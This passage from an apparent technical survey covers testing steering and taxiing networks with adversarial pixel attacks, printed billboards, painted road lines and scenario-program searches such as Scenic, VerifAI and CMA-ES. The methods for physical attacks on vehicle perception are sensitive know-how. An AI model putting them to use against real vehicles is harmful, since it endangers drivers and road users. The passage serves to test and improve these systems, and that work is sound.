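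A five-step iterated version of FGSM succeeded on 59.2% of images for Epoch, 31.8% for DAVE-2 and 16.2% for VGG16. The other four attacks succeeded on 91.2% to 100% of images. One used Adam, a standard optimiser, for up to 100 steps per image. Another trained a second neural network to generate the perturbations. The remaining two searched for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on nearly every image.

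These percentages are not a fair ranking of the algorithms, because the attacks had no common limit on how far they could change an image. The perturbation-generating network could shift each pixel value by up to 0.3. The iterated FGSM had a setting of 0.01, so five steps could shift a pixel value by at most 0.05.

These attacks also did not look for the largest possible error. The Adam attack, for example, pulls the output towards f(x₀) + 0.3 rather than as far as possible. On one road image, it moved Epoch's output from −0.04 to 0.27, while a universal pattern moved it to 0.67.

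Deng and colleagues also tested whether images made to fool one network fooled the others. The success rate averaged only about 4%, although universal patterns made for VGG16 fooled DAVE-2 30% of the time. This supports the DeepXplore team's reply to Foretellix that many adversarial examples do not carry over between networks. If a pattern changes one network's steering output by more than 0.3 and barely affects another's, comparing the two outputs will usually expose it.

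None of the four defences in the study stopped all the attacks. Feature squeezing was the most broadly effective. It runs the network again on a simplified version of the image, such as one with fewer colours, and raises an alarm if the output changes too much. At its best setting, it detected 78% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary images.

### Attacks on newer driving models

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart. It tests FGSM and PGD on small physical cars following a track. A ResNet-18 network picked a target point on the road ahead, and the point's horizontal position set the steering. FGSM disturbed the steering moderately and added little computation. PGD disturbed it substantially, often with rapid oscillations, but lowered the frame rate because every step needs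 another gradient and the network has only 33 milliseconds per image. A developer who tests recorded images has no such time limit.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that output a path instead of a steering angle. Each planner scores a fixed list of candidate paths and follows the highest-scoring one. Three of the lists contain between 4,096 and 16,384 paths. A small change in the image can switch the planner from a safe path to a very different one, whereas a steering angle changes continuously.

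Picking the highest-scoring path has no useful gradient, so during the search Bouzidi and colleagues replaced that step with a weighted average of all the paths. Their objective rewards drifting sideways, braking suddenly and driving forward regardless of other vehicles. They changed only the front camera's image, using 20 PGD steps with ε = 8/255. On NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners, the attack lowered the planners' scores by 39.8% to 80.1% and produced collisions in 25.8% to 50.7% of scenarios. The attack took one or two seconds per image on an ordinary graphics card. Attacks that used the planner's training loss, or tried to disrupt its internal image features, did less damage within the same limits.

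### One billboard for a whole drive

All these attacks except the universal ones design a new pattern for each image, and all of them alter the image after the camera has taken it. Somebody who wants to put a pattern beside a road has to print it once, and it has to work as the car approaches. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepBillboard*, therefore optimised a single billboard over all the frames of a drive. In the notation used here, their objective is

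max over Δ of Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), f(xᵢ) )

Δ (delta) is the pattern on the billboard and xᵢ is frame i of the video. The function pᵢ places the pattern in that frame with the right position, size and perspective, and L measures how much the pattern changes the network's steering output. The attack sums L over the frames because a pattern that causes a huge error in one frame may have no effect in the next.

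Zhou and colleagues first drove past a plain billboard with contrasting corners so that they could locate it in every frame. Their program computes the gradient for each frame in a batch and keeps only the few billboard pixels with the most influence. It maps these changes back onto the billboard and resolves conflicts where changes from different frames give different colours. It usually keeps the new pattern only if the total deviation has grown, but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The program also corrects for the way light alters colours on camera and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

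In digital tests, Zhou and colleagues inserted the patterns into seven recorded scenes of 20 to 80 frames each. They tested Epoch and three variants of DAVE-2 that match the descriptions of DeepXplore's three networks. The average deviation reached 41.93 degrees in the worst combination of network and scene. The variant with dropout was the most resistant, with averages from 0.44 to 25.01 degrees. Zhou and colleagues attribute its resistance to dropout and to training images cropped to the road surface, which reduced the billboard's influence.

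For the physical tests, they printed the patterns on a six-by-four-foot board. They recorded the preparation videos at 10 miles per hour along three slightly different routes, then filmed the finished billboard from a car travelling at 20 miles per hour. The table compares the average deviation they predicted from the preparation videos with the average they measured.

| Conditions | Intended direction | Predicted | Measured | Frames above 19.8° |
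|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 19% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 26% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 0% |

The billboards pushed the steering in the intended direction every time. In Zhou and colleagues' figures, the measured deviation was between 32% and 77% of the prediction, although they write that it was often only slightly lower. The tests cover only 900 frames, about 30 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

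The threshold of 19.8 degrees is the error that would take a car one metre off course in a third of a second at 20 miles per hour. This calculation treats the steering error as an error in the direction of travel, but a real car takes time to change direction after its wheels turn. Also, if the network's output is a steering-wheel angle, the wheels turn much less than 19.8 degrees.

In these tests, a person drove the car straight past the billboard, and the network only processed the video afterwards. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a driving simulator, printed patterns could change a model's predicted direction while other parts of the driving system overrode the prediction.

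### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

DeepXplore needs a second network to detect errors. If two networks' outputs differ by D on an image, at least one network is wrong by D/2 or more, whatever the correct angle is. A single-network attack that uses f(x₀) as its reference identifies which network is wrong, but it relies on the original output being reasonable. If the network was already wrong by 0.10 on the seed and the attack moves its output by 0.30, the resulting error is only guaranteed to be at least 0.20.

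The attacks also differ in the image changes they allow. DeepXplore's lighting constraint allows large changes in brightness only, while a norm ball allows any change that is small enough. DeepBillboard allows large, arbitrary changes, but only on one flat surface, and the same pattern has to work in every frame.

A gradient attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, even among the inputs its constraint allows. The worst-case error may be much larger than the one the attack finds, because the search is local. DeepXplore gives an even looser bound, since it stops at the first disagreement.

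Zhang and colleagues found that an iterated search can move the steering much further than FGSM. Their paper, UniAda, appeared in 2026, although its manuscript number suggests that the work dates from 2023. Their tests include CILRS, a network that controls both steering and speed, on seven simulated driving videos. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM, which made a new pattern for every frame, moved the steering to the right by 1.0 degree on average. An iterated search with the same loss moved it by 22.2 degrees, even though it had to use one pattern for a whole video. The full UniAda method, which also adjusts the balance between steering and speed as it runs, moved it by 29.2 degrees.

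Every pattern that UniAda found was also available to FGSM, so the worst-case deviation for separate frames must average at least 29.2 degrees. FGSM may have done so badly partly because its loss combined steering with speed and its single step mostly affected speed. Its speed deviation was about half that of the iterated search. But an iterated attack that designed a pattern for each frame also reached only 16.6 degrees. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise reports errors roughly three times as large for PGD as for FGSM, on networks that predict paths.

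Settings unrelated to the network's safety also change the result. Zhou and colleagues got larger deviations when they started the search from a yellow billboard than from a green one. The largest possible deviation doesn't depend on the starting colour, so at least one of those searches didn't find it.

A weak search can therefore make a defence look successful. When Deng and colleagues retrained VGG16 with images from the perturbation-generating network added to its training data, the success rate of the iterated FGSM fell from 16.2% to 3.1%, but the Adam attack's success rate rose slightly, from 95.8% to 96.8%.

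## Describing road scenes by parameters: simulators and scenario languages

These attacks all search over tens of thousands of pixel values. A driving simulator allows a search over the scene parameters θ instead. CARLA, an open-source simulator, takes a description of a scene and computes what a camera on the car would record. Docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, the documentation of a CARLA programming library, lists weather settings for cloud, rain, puddles, wind, the direction and height of the sun, and the density and distance of fog. Each additional car adds a position, heading, model and colour. A test might vary five to thirty of these parameters and fix the rest.

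### The case for searching scenes

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, argue that testers should give priority to changes that could arise naturally where the network operates. Pixel attacks usually ignore that context, though Dreossi and colleagues still think arbitrary pixel changes are worth studying for security. Part of the problem is the number of possible images. For colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, there are 256^1,800,000, a number with more than four million digits.

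They also argue that many of a network's errors are harmless. They analyse an automatic braking system that must stay at least two metres from obstacles, once with an image classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. The search for misclassified images then concentrates on situations where the car keeps its distance only if the classifier is right. In one test they varied the distance to a car ahead, its sideways position and the brightness of the image. The classifier misclassified some images where the other car was too far away to be a hazard. It also failed on a car that was close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, which could bring the two cars dangerously near each other.

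The method is harder to apply to steering, because a steering network can be wrong by any amount and most images have no single correct angle. The tester would need to replace the perfect classifier with a reference controller, and the always-wrong classifier with a limit on the steering error.

The argument from naturalness is also limited, because a low sun, dense fog and a badly parked car are each ordinary but may very rarely occur together. A failure that is easy to describe with scene parameters may still be unlikely.

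A failure that is easy to describe can still be hard to fix. In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues connected the braking system to a network that detects cows on the road, and retrained the network with images it had misclassified. The car still hit the obstacle in the bad configurations, but at a lower speed.

### A Scenic program, line by line

Choosing every parameter independently at random gives poor scenes. Twelve cars placed this way would face sideways or overlap. A scenario language lets the tester state how the parts of a scene relate to one another. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, present a language of this kind, in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The following program, in the syntax of their paper, describes a camera car that follows its lane past a parked car:

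```
1  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
2  param sun_altitude = Range(5, 60)
3  param fog_density = Range(0, 80)
4  ego = Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior
5  spot = OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
6  parked = Car left of spot by Range(0.1, 1.0)
7  require (distance to parked) >= 10
```

1. The first line loads Scenic's library for CARLA, which defines objects such as `Car` and gives access to the roads. The tester names the map when starting the program.
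2. `Range(5, 60)` draws a number between 5 and 60, with all values equally likely. Here it is the sun's height above the horizon in degrees, which stands in for the time of day. The program never produces a night scene.
3. Fog density gets a uniform distribution from 0 to 80 on CARLA's scale.
4. `ego` is the car that carries the camera. The program gives it no position, so Scenic uses the default, a random point on the road with the car facing the direction of traffic. `FollowLaneBehavior` is a ready-made controller that keeps the car in its lane.
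5. This line picks a random point on the visible part of the kerb beside the camera car's lanes. The point has a direction as well as a position, and both come from the road.
6. A second car stands to the left of that point, with a gap of 10 centimetres to 1 metre between its side and the kerb. Scenic works out the position of the car's centre from its width, which depends on the model it draws.
7. The last line is a hard requirement. Scenic discards any scene in which the parked car is less than 10 metres away.

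The names in lines 2 and 3 have no built-in meaning in Scenic, so the code that connects Scenic to CARLA has to copy the two values into CARLA's weather settings. Scenic's own CARLA library has a single `weather` parameter instead.

The program therefore varies six continuous quantities: sun, fog, two coordinates for the camera car, the point along the kerb and the gap. Models and colours also vary, because Scenic can choose them at random when the program doesn't specify them (*David vs. Goliath*, 2025).

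By default, Scenic also requires objects to lie within the permitted area, to be visible from the camera car and not to overlap. The visibility check uses only distance and viewing angle, so a parked car can pass even when fog makes it impossible to see in the image.

Scenic meets the requirements by rejection sampling, which means it draws complete scenes and discards them until one satisfies every condition. For all the reasonable programs they tried, Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds. Ruling out impossible positions in advance, such as places where a car would not fit on the road, could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. If the requirements contradict each other, the sampling never ends.

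### From a sampled scene to an image

A sampled scene is a list of concrete values, one for each property of each object and each global parameter. Scenic connects to CARLA, loads the map, creates the cars at the sampled positions and sets the weather. CARLA then renders the camera image, x = R(θ), and the tester gives it to the steering network. To produce a sequence of images, Scenic sends each car's next action to CARLA every 0.1 seconds by default and reads back the new positions.

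The same procedure works with other simulators. Fremont and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V for their main experiments, which were on a network that detects cars. Their interface to the game created the cars and set the camera, the time of day and one of 14 types of weather. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) instead uses Scenic programs to find matching images in existing labelled data.

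The simulator stores the positions of the lane and the car, so the tester can calculate a reference steering angle for every image without a human driver. The angle still depends on a design choice, as DAVE-2's labels for shifted images did. CARLA is an ordinary renderer, so it outputs the image but not its derivatives with respect to the scene parameters.

Fremont and colleagues also use programs to investigate failures they have found. They write the failing scene as a program with fixed values, then let some properties vary while holding the others constant. If changing the parked car's colour makes the failure disappear but no change in the fog does, the cause is more likely to involve colour than fog.

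### One program, two questions

Testing a network on scenes sampled from the unmodified program gives an estimate of its failure rate. If the network fails on 20 of 1,000 sampled scenes, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. This is the rate among the scenes that Scenic accepts, because the distribution D includes the effect of the hard requirements.

A tester can also ignore the probabilities and use only the ranges and hard requirements, which define the set Θ of allowed scenes. The tester can then search Θ for the worst-case error. Fremont and colleagues support this by letting a program leave certain values to an outside failure-search tool, such as VerifAI, instead of giving those values a fixed distribution.

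Changing a single line of a scenario can change the failure rate without changing the worst-case error. Suppose a network fails exactly when fog density exceeds 60. With `Range(0, 80)`, the failure rate is 25%. With `TruncatedNormal(0, 20, 0, 80)`, a bell curve centred on clear air and cut off at 0 and 80, it is 0.26%. The worst-case error is the same because both versions allow the same fog densities.

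Soft requirements have a similar effect. The statement `require[0.9] C` makes Scenic enforce condition C with probability 0.9, so C holds in at least 90% of scenes. Scenes that violate C become rarer but remain possible, so the failure rate can change while Θ stays the same.

Some programs are suited only to estimating the failure rate. Scenic's `mutate` command adds Gaussian noise to an object's position and heading. The noise is unbounded, so a parked car could in principle land anywhere that the requirements allow. Scenes in which it lands far from its original position are so improbable that they hardly affect the failure rate, but any of them could determine the worst-case error.

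### Paracosm and OpenSCENARIO

*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) is another programming framework for driving tests. Testers can use it to describe roads, environmental conditions and how other cars and pedestrians react over time. Majumdar and colleagues define a measure of how well a set of tests covers the possible parameter settings, whereas Scenic centres on a probability distribution.

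For parameters with a few separate values, the measure draws on combinatorial testing, which usually checks whether the tests include every combination of values for each small group of parameters. Ten parameters with three values each have 59,049 complete combinations, but a few dozen tests can include every pair of values. For continuous parameters, Majumdar and colleagues use low-dispersion sequences, which spread the tests so that no large region stays empty. The measure tracks coverage of situations rather than neurons, which is much closer to what Foretellix wanted from DeepXplore. It doesn't give a failure rate, because it ignores how common each situation is, or a worst-case error, because well-spread tests can still miss a small region of failures.

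The vehicle industry also has a standard for describing scenarios, OpenSCENARIO, from the standards organisation ASAM. ASAM split versions 1.x and 2.x into two separate standards to prevent confusion. One of these, OpenSCENARIO XML, reached version 1.4.0 in May 2026 (ASAM, 2026). It suits precise manoeuvres in which one event triggers another, such as a car changing lane once it reaches a given position. Testers can put parameters in a file and reuse it with different values. ASAM warns that different simulators may give different results for the same file.

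OpenSCENARIO DSL is a programming language, so it is closer to Scenic. ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 in March 2026 for large-scale testing, and this version supports checks and coverage measures as well as road scenes. Foretellix is one of the companies that wrote it.

ASAM's *Terms and definitions* defines a logical scenario as one that leaves some parameters open and gives a range of values for each. These ranges are enough to define Θ. A tester who wants a failure rate must also choose a distribution over them, and the rate depends on that choice.

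### What the parameters leave out

A search over θ cannot find a failure that depends on something θ omits. The seven-line program has no rain, pedestrians, worn lane markings or dirt on the lens. It has no strips of fresh tar either, so a network that mistakes one for a lane marking could pass every test. The search also cannot find DeepBillboard's patterns, because the program doesn't put a billboard beside the road.

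Scenic is also limited by the simulator, because it can vary any parameter the simulator exposes but no others. In Grand Theft Auto V, Fremont and colleagues could choose among 13 car models and change a car's overall colour, but they could not otherwise change its shape. Adding parameters also makes the search harder. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six parameters takes a million images, and thirty parameters would take 10³⁰.

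A search that finds no failures is evidence only about the chosen parameters and ranges. If the scenario program keeps the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, the test leaves out night driving and the glare just before sunset.

### Measuring the distance between scenes

A gradient attack can return the smallest pixel change it found that causes an error. Doing the same for scenes requires a measure of distance between two values of the scene parameters θ. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a search over abstract scenes that uses a function to measure how similar two scenes are. A good function is hard to choose because distances in metres, light levels in lux and types of weather have no common unit.

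One obvious choice divides each difference by a scale sᵢ before combining them:

d(θ, θ′) = √( Σᵢ ((θᵢ − θ′ᵢ) / sᵢ)² )

Which failure is nearest depends on the scale chosen for each parameter. Suppose a network steers correctly with a fog density of 10 and a gap of 0.4 metres between the parked car and the kerb, but fails if the fog rises to 30 or the gap widens to 0.7 metres. If each scale is the width of the parameter's range in the program, the fog failure is at a distance of 20/80, or 0.25, and the gap failure is at 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. If the tester then widens the range of gaps to between 0.1 and 3.1 metres, the gap failure's distance falls to 0.3/3.0, or 0.10, and it becomes the nearest failure although neither scene has changed.

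Even within one parameter, equal steps can change the image by different amounts. Lowering the sun from 10 degrees to 5 lengthens shadows much more than lowering it from 60 to 55. CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h* limits cloudiness to values between 0 and 100, but going from 10 to 20 may not change an image by the same amount as going from 80 to 90. Types of weather have no numerical order, so the tester has to decide whether rain is closer to clear weather than snow is.

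Comparing the two rendered images avoids the problem of units but brings back the weaknesses of pixel distance. A cloud passing in front of the sun changes almost every pixel, while a distant pedestrian stepping into the road changes only a few. Defining the worst-case error over Θ requires deciding which scenes to allow, but it doesn't require a distance between them. A claim like "the network is safe for all scenes close to this one" does require a distance, so it has no clear meaning until someone has chosen and justified the parameters' scales.

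### Programs written by language models

Writing scenario programs takes skill, and several groups have tried using language models to write them. *LeGEND* (2024) used two models in sequence to turn accident reports into logical scenarios, which a conventional search then explored.

In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) present a system that turns written descriptions into Scenic code. It splits each description into parts, such as the road, the tested car and other road users, then writes the code for each part in turn, using the earlier code and similar examples as context. They tested it on 123 descriptions from a CARLA benchmark, American crash data and United Nations vehicle regulations.

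With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, 76.42% of the programs ran in the simulator. Human evaluators gave the programs that ran an average score of 76.12% for matching the description. The product of the two figures is 58.17%, which Gao and colleagues call framework accuracy. It is an average score that counts programs that didn't run as zero, not the percentage of programs that were correct.

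| Method, all with Gemini 3 Flash | Programs that ran | Framework accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76.42% | 58.17% |
| ChatScene, which assembles stored pieces of code | 30.08% | 11.03% |
| The method of *David vs. Goliath*, which writes the whole program at once | 16.26% | 10.86% |

Chat2Scenic's working programs scored below their average on objects such as cars and pedestrians, with 58.16%, compared with 90.65% for the road and 96% for weather and time of day. Object errors matter because a test of how a car passes a cyclist is of little use if the cyclist is in the wrong place. If only objects counted and programs that failed to run scored zero, the overall score would be about 44%.

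The results also depend heavily on the model and its instructions. Without syntax rules or examples, Gemini 3 Flash produced no program that ran. The five openly available models in the comparison, with 20 to 30 billion parameters each, reached at most 1.62% even with the full instructions.

Another approach gives the language model less to write. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), Safa, Jiang and Zheng used GPT-4o mini to read crash reports and sketches, then fill in a fixed form with entries for weather, road type, vehicles and traffic violations. Ordinary software then used a template to turn the form into a Scenic program. *ScenicRules* (2026) also generates some of its programs from a structured list of manoeuvres and positions.

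Safa and colleagues compared the completed forms for 50 crashes with versions written by people. Accuracy was 100% for the environment and the road, 98% for the violations and 97% for the vehicles. These figures measure how well the model extracted facts from a report, not whether it could write a working program, so they are not comparable with Chat2Scenic's 76.42%.

The template also supplies details that the reports lack. It turns a base speed of 10 metres per second into a range from 8 to 12, and if a report doesn't give the other vehicle's direction, the template sets it to oncoming because that is the most dangerous case. These defaults are reasonable in a search for failures, but they make a failure rate from the same program hard to interpret because they don't reflect how fast people drive or how often they meet oncoming cars.

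## Searching scene parameters without gradients

A search over scene parameters usually has to work without gradients, because most simulators, including CARLA, don't supply derivatives with respect to θ. Some parameters, such as cloud type, have no derivative at all because they take only a few separate values. In a closed-loop test, the derivative would also have to pass through every step of the drive. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, point out that the only way to learn the exact effect of a change to the scene is to drive the car through the changed scene.

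The search is therefore black-box even for a developer who has the network's weights. A program called the searcher proposes values for θ, the simulator runs the drive, and the searcher receives a score. A drive typically takes several seconds or more, so the searcher has to find failures within hundreds or thousands of trials.

### Turning a requirement into a number

A pass-or-fail score gives the search no guidance until it finds its first failure. VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, instead gives each run a continuous score called the robustness value, ρ (rho). This is the margin by which one run met one requirement, not a network's robustness to changed inputs.

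Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used VerifAI to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The team wrote this in metric temporal logic, a notation for requirements about how quantities change over time. If c(t) is the plane's sideways distance from the centreline at time t, the robustness value for "always within 1.5 metres" is

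ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |c(t)|)

This is the smallest margin during the run. It is positive if the plane stayed inside the limit throughout and negative if it ever went outside.

Many of the tests started the plane up to 8 metres from the centreline, where it breaks that requirement immediately. For these, the team required the plane to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. The robustness value becomes

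ρ = max over s from 0 to 10 of [ min over t ≥ s of (1.5 − |c(t)|) ]

where s is the moment from which the limit applies. Two invented runs, measured every five seconds, show the calculation:

| Time (s) | Run A: distance (m) | Run A: margin (m) | Run B: distance (m) | Run B: margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −2.5 | 4.0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
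| 15 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

For run A, applying the limit from 0, 5 or 10 seconds gives smallest margins of −2.5, −0.7 and 0.2. The largest is 0.2, so the run passes with 20 centimetres to spare. The same calculation for run B gives −0.4, so it fails by 40 centimetres. A search that minimises ρ would treat run A as promising even though it passed, because a slightly different scene might fail.

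The robustness value depends only on the worst moment, so exceeding the limit by 40 centimetres for an instant gives the same value as exceeding it by that much for ten seconds. A requirement that combines metres with degrees also needs a common scale, the same difficulty that arises when measuring the distance between two scenes.

### What each searcher remembers

Random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, so it is slow to find rare failures. However, the fraction of its runs that fail directly estimates the failure rate.

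Halton sampling spreads its trials evenly over the allowed ranges. The first five trials set the first parameter 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8 of the way along its range, and the second parameter 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 7/9 of the way. Each new point depends only on how many points have been tried, not on their scores.

Grid search works through a fixed list of combinations and records its place in the list. With ten values per parameter and ten seconds per run, the running time grows with the number of parameters as follows. The last column assumes sixteen simulators running at once, the number that Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) used for *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*.

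| Parameters | Runs | One simulator | Sixteen simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 17 minutes | 1 minute |
| 5 | 100,000 | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3,170 years | 198 years |

A grid is still practical for three parameters. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses eleven values each for the tested car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The results from all 1,331 combinations are used to check whether a faster search finds the same failures. Categories can also keep a grid small. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) describes driving environments by two types of scene, four seasons, three types of weather and day or night, which makes 48 combinations before adding other road users.

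Bayesian optimization remembers every setting it has tried and the score of each. From these it builds a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts a score μ (mu) for any untried setting and gives an uncertainty σ for the prediction. The next trial goes to the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, y_max. Boloor and colleagues, who maximise their score, use the formula

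EI = (μ − y_max) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y_max) / σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A setting with a predicted score of 9 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has an expected improvement of only 0.004. One with a predicted score of 7 and an uncertainty of 4 has an expected improvement of 0.52, so the searcher tries it first even though its predicted score is lower. Updating the model takes extra computation at each trial, which is worthwhile when a simulated drive takes much longer.

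The cross-entropy method maintains a probability distribution over the scene parameters. It draws a batch of scenes from this distribution, selects those with the worst outcomes, shifts the distribution towards them and draws again. It stores nothing about individual trials beyond their effect on the distribution.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also keeps a distribution, described by a centre and a covariance matrix. The matrix records how far to vary each parameter and which parameters to vary together. For example, if raising the camera and tilting it down both help, the next batch contains more scenes with a higher camera tilted further down. With 10 parameters, the centre has 10 numbers and the matrix has 55 distinct ones. CMA-ES usually starts around one seed scene, so it is good at finding nearby failures but may never reach a different kind of failure far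 away.

### TaxiNet and the afternoon shadow

TaxiNet's network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into steering. Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues the system without saying which images it had used to train the network, so they couldn't aim their tests at gaps in the training data.

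The tests varied six parameters in the X-Plane flight simulator: the plane's position along and across the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. Each run lasted 30 seconds. TaxiNet met the ten-second requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 randomly sampled runs, and the plane left the runway in 9.1%.

Random sampling was enough to find these failures. Because the samples were random, 44.8% is an estimate of the failure rate over the sampled distribution, with a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. That distribution included starts 8 metres off the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off. If planes seldom begin taxiing like that, the failure rate in service would differ.

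VerifAI stores each run's parameters with its robustness value, and plots of this table suggested causes of the failures. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off course around 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear.

A third pattern, harder to explain, was that TaxiNet performed poorly between 2 and 3 pm under clear skies, although the image was bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They wrote a scenario that varied only the time of day, used Halton sampling to spread the times evenly, and ran it with and without shadows. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This is strong evidence that shadows were the cause, because nothing else changed between the two tests.

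They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The plane then met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network rather than the controller.

Retraining on new images from the same scenario program helped:

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random images | 82% | 3.9% |
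| New images from Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other retrained versions over the rest of the runway.

Fremont and colleagues then tried the cross-entropy method on the version trained with new random images. After about 1,200 runs, it placed 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400, and 5% in the first 200 metres. The network does worst in these places, and the search found them without anyone reading a plot.

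Training on the failures the search found was less successful. Adding 20% more images from the general scenario raised the share of successful runs from 82% to 85%. Adding the same number of images from the cross-entropy search left the share at 82%, and adding images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%.

### Black lines on a simulated road

Boloor and colleagues searched for black lines that could be painted on the road to make a car crash. They chose lines because lines resemble skid marks and, in their view, would confuse few human drivers. They ran the tests in the CARLA simulator on two driving networks supplied with it, mainly one trained to imitate human drivers. That network takes a camera image, the car's speed and a high-level command such as "turn left", and outputs steering, throttle and braking.

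One line has two parameters, its position and its angle. Two parallel lines have a third, the gap between them, and two independent lines have four. Boloor and colleagues estimate that a grid search over two independent lines would take 12,960 runs and about 45 days. At their own figure of 20 to 40 seconds per run, it would take only three to six days on one simulator. The case against a grid is therefore weaker than they suggest at four parameters, although it quickly becomes overwhelming as more are added.

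The Bayesian optimization began with 400 random trials and then chose 600 more. On a left turn, a straight road and a right turn, it found more distinct successful patterns in 1,000 runs than random search or a grid search limited to the same number of runs. It pulled ahead only after the random trials. At the reported speed, the search takes 6 to 11 hours on one simulator.

The choice of score mattered at least as much as the choice of search method. Boloor and colleagues compared three scores: the sum of the steering angles, the distance between the car's path and its normal path, and the absolute change in steering summed over the frames. The table gives the share of the 600 optimized runs in which the car entered the opposite lane.

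| Score to maximise | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1% | 24.5% |
| Distance from the normal path | 35.4% | 76.2% | 40.2% |
| Absolute change in steering | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% |

On the straight road, the first score makes the network look almost immune to the lines, while the other two show failures in about three-quarters of the runs. The first score sums the steering changes, so it misses failures when the network corrects itself. If the lines change the steering by −0.3 for ten frames and the network then steers back by 0.3 for ten, the changes add up to zero and their absolute values to 6, although the car may already have crossed into the other lane.

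The optimizer chose the runs, so these percentages, like DeepXplore's counts, are not failure rates. Severity also varied by road. With the absolute change as the score, 95.2% of the right-turn runs ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on the straight road and none on the left turn.

Yang and colleagues object that 1,000 simulated drives per search require too much computation for large-scale testing, and they replace most of the drives with a gradient calculation.

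### Failures close to a correct answer

A network can fail on scenes drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues studied this in object classifiers (*Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, 2021), so their results apply to steering only by analogy. They rendered about 500,000 training images of objects from 11 categories, with every camera and lighting parameter drawn from a known range.

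The search starts with a correctly classified image and uses CMA-ES to vary the camera or the lights. In each generation, it renders a batch of nearby scenes, ranks them by the classifier's output probability, and moves towards the most promising ones. It stops at the first misclassification or after 15 generations. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, it found an error from 71% of the starting images by changing the camera and from 42% by changing the lights. On average, the camera position changed by only 1.83% of its range. The camera search succeeded 85% to 86% of the time on three transformer networks, which are a newer design.

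Random sampling is the baseline for those success rates. ResNet18 classified only 75% of fresh random images of familiar objects correctly, so ten random images would include at least one error about 94% of the time. Random images are therefore enough to show that errors exist inside the training distribution. The search also shows that an error usually lies very close to a correct answer.

An experiment on simple numerical data separates the two findings better. Madan and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two widely separated groups of points, and the networks classified over 99% of new points correctly. Unless the training set was very large, CMA-ES could start from nearly any correctly classified point and find an error inside the distribution. Adding 20,000 of these errors to 100,000 training points with 100 dimensions didn't lower the search's success rate. Training TaxiNet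 on failures also gave disappointing results.

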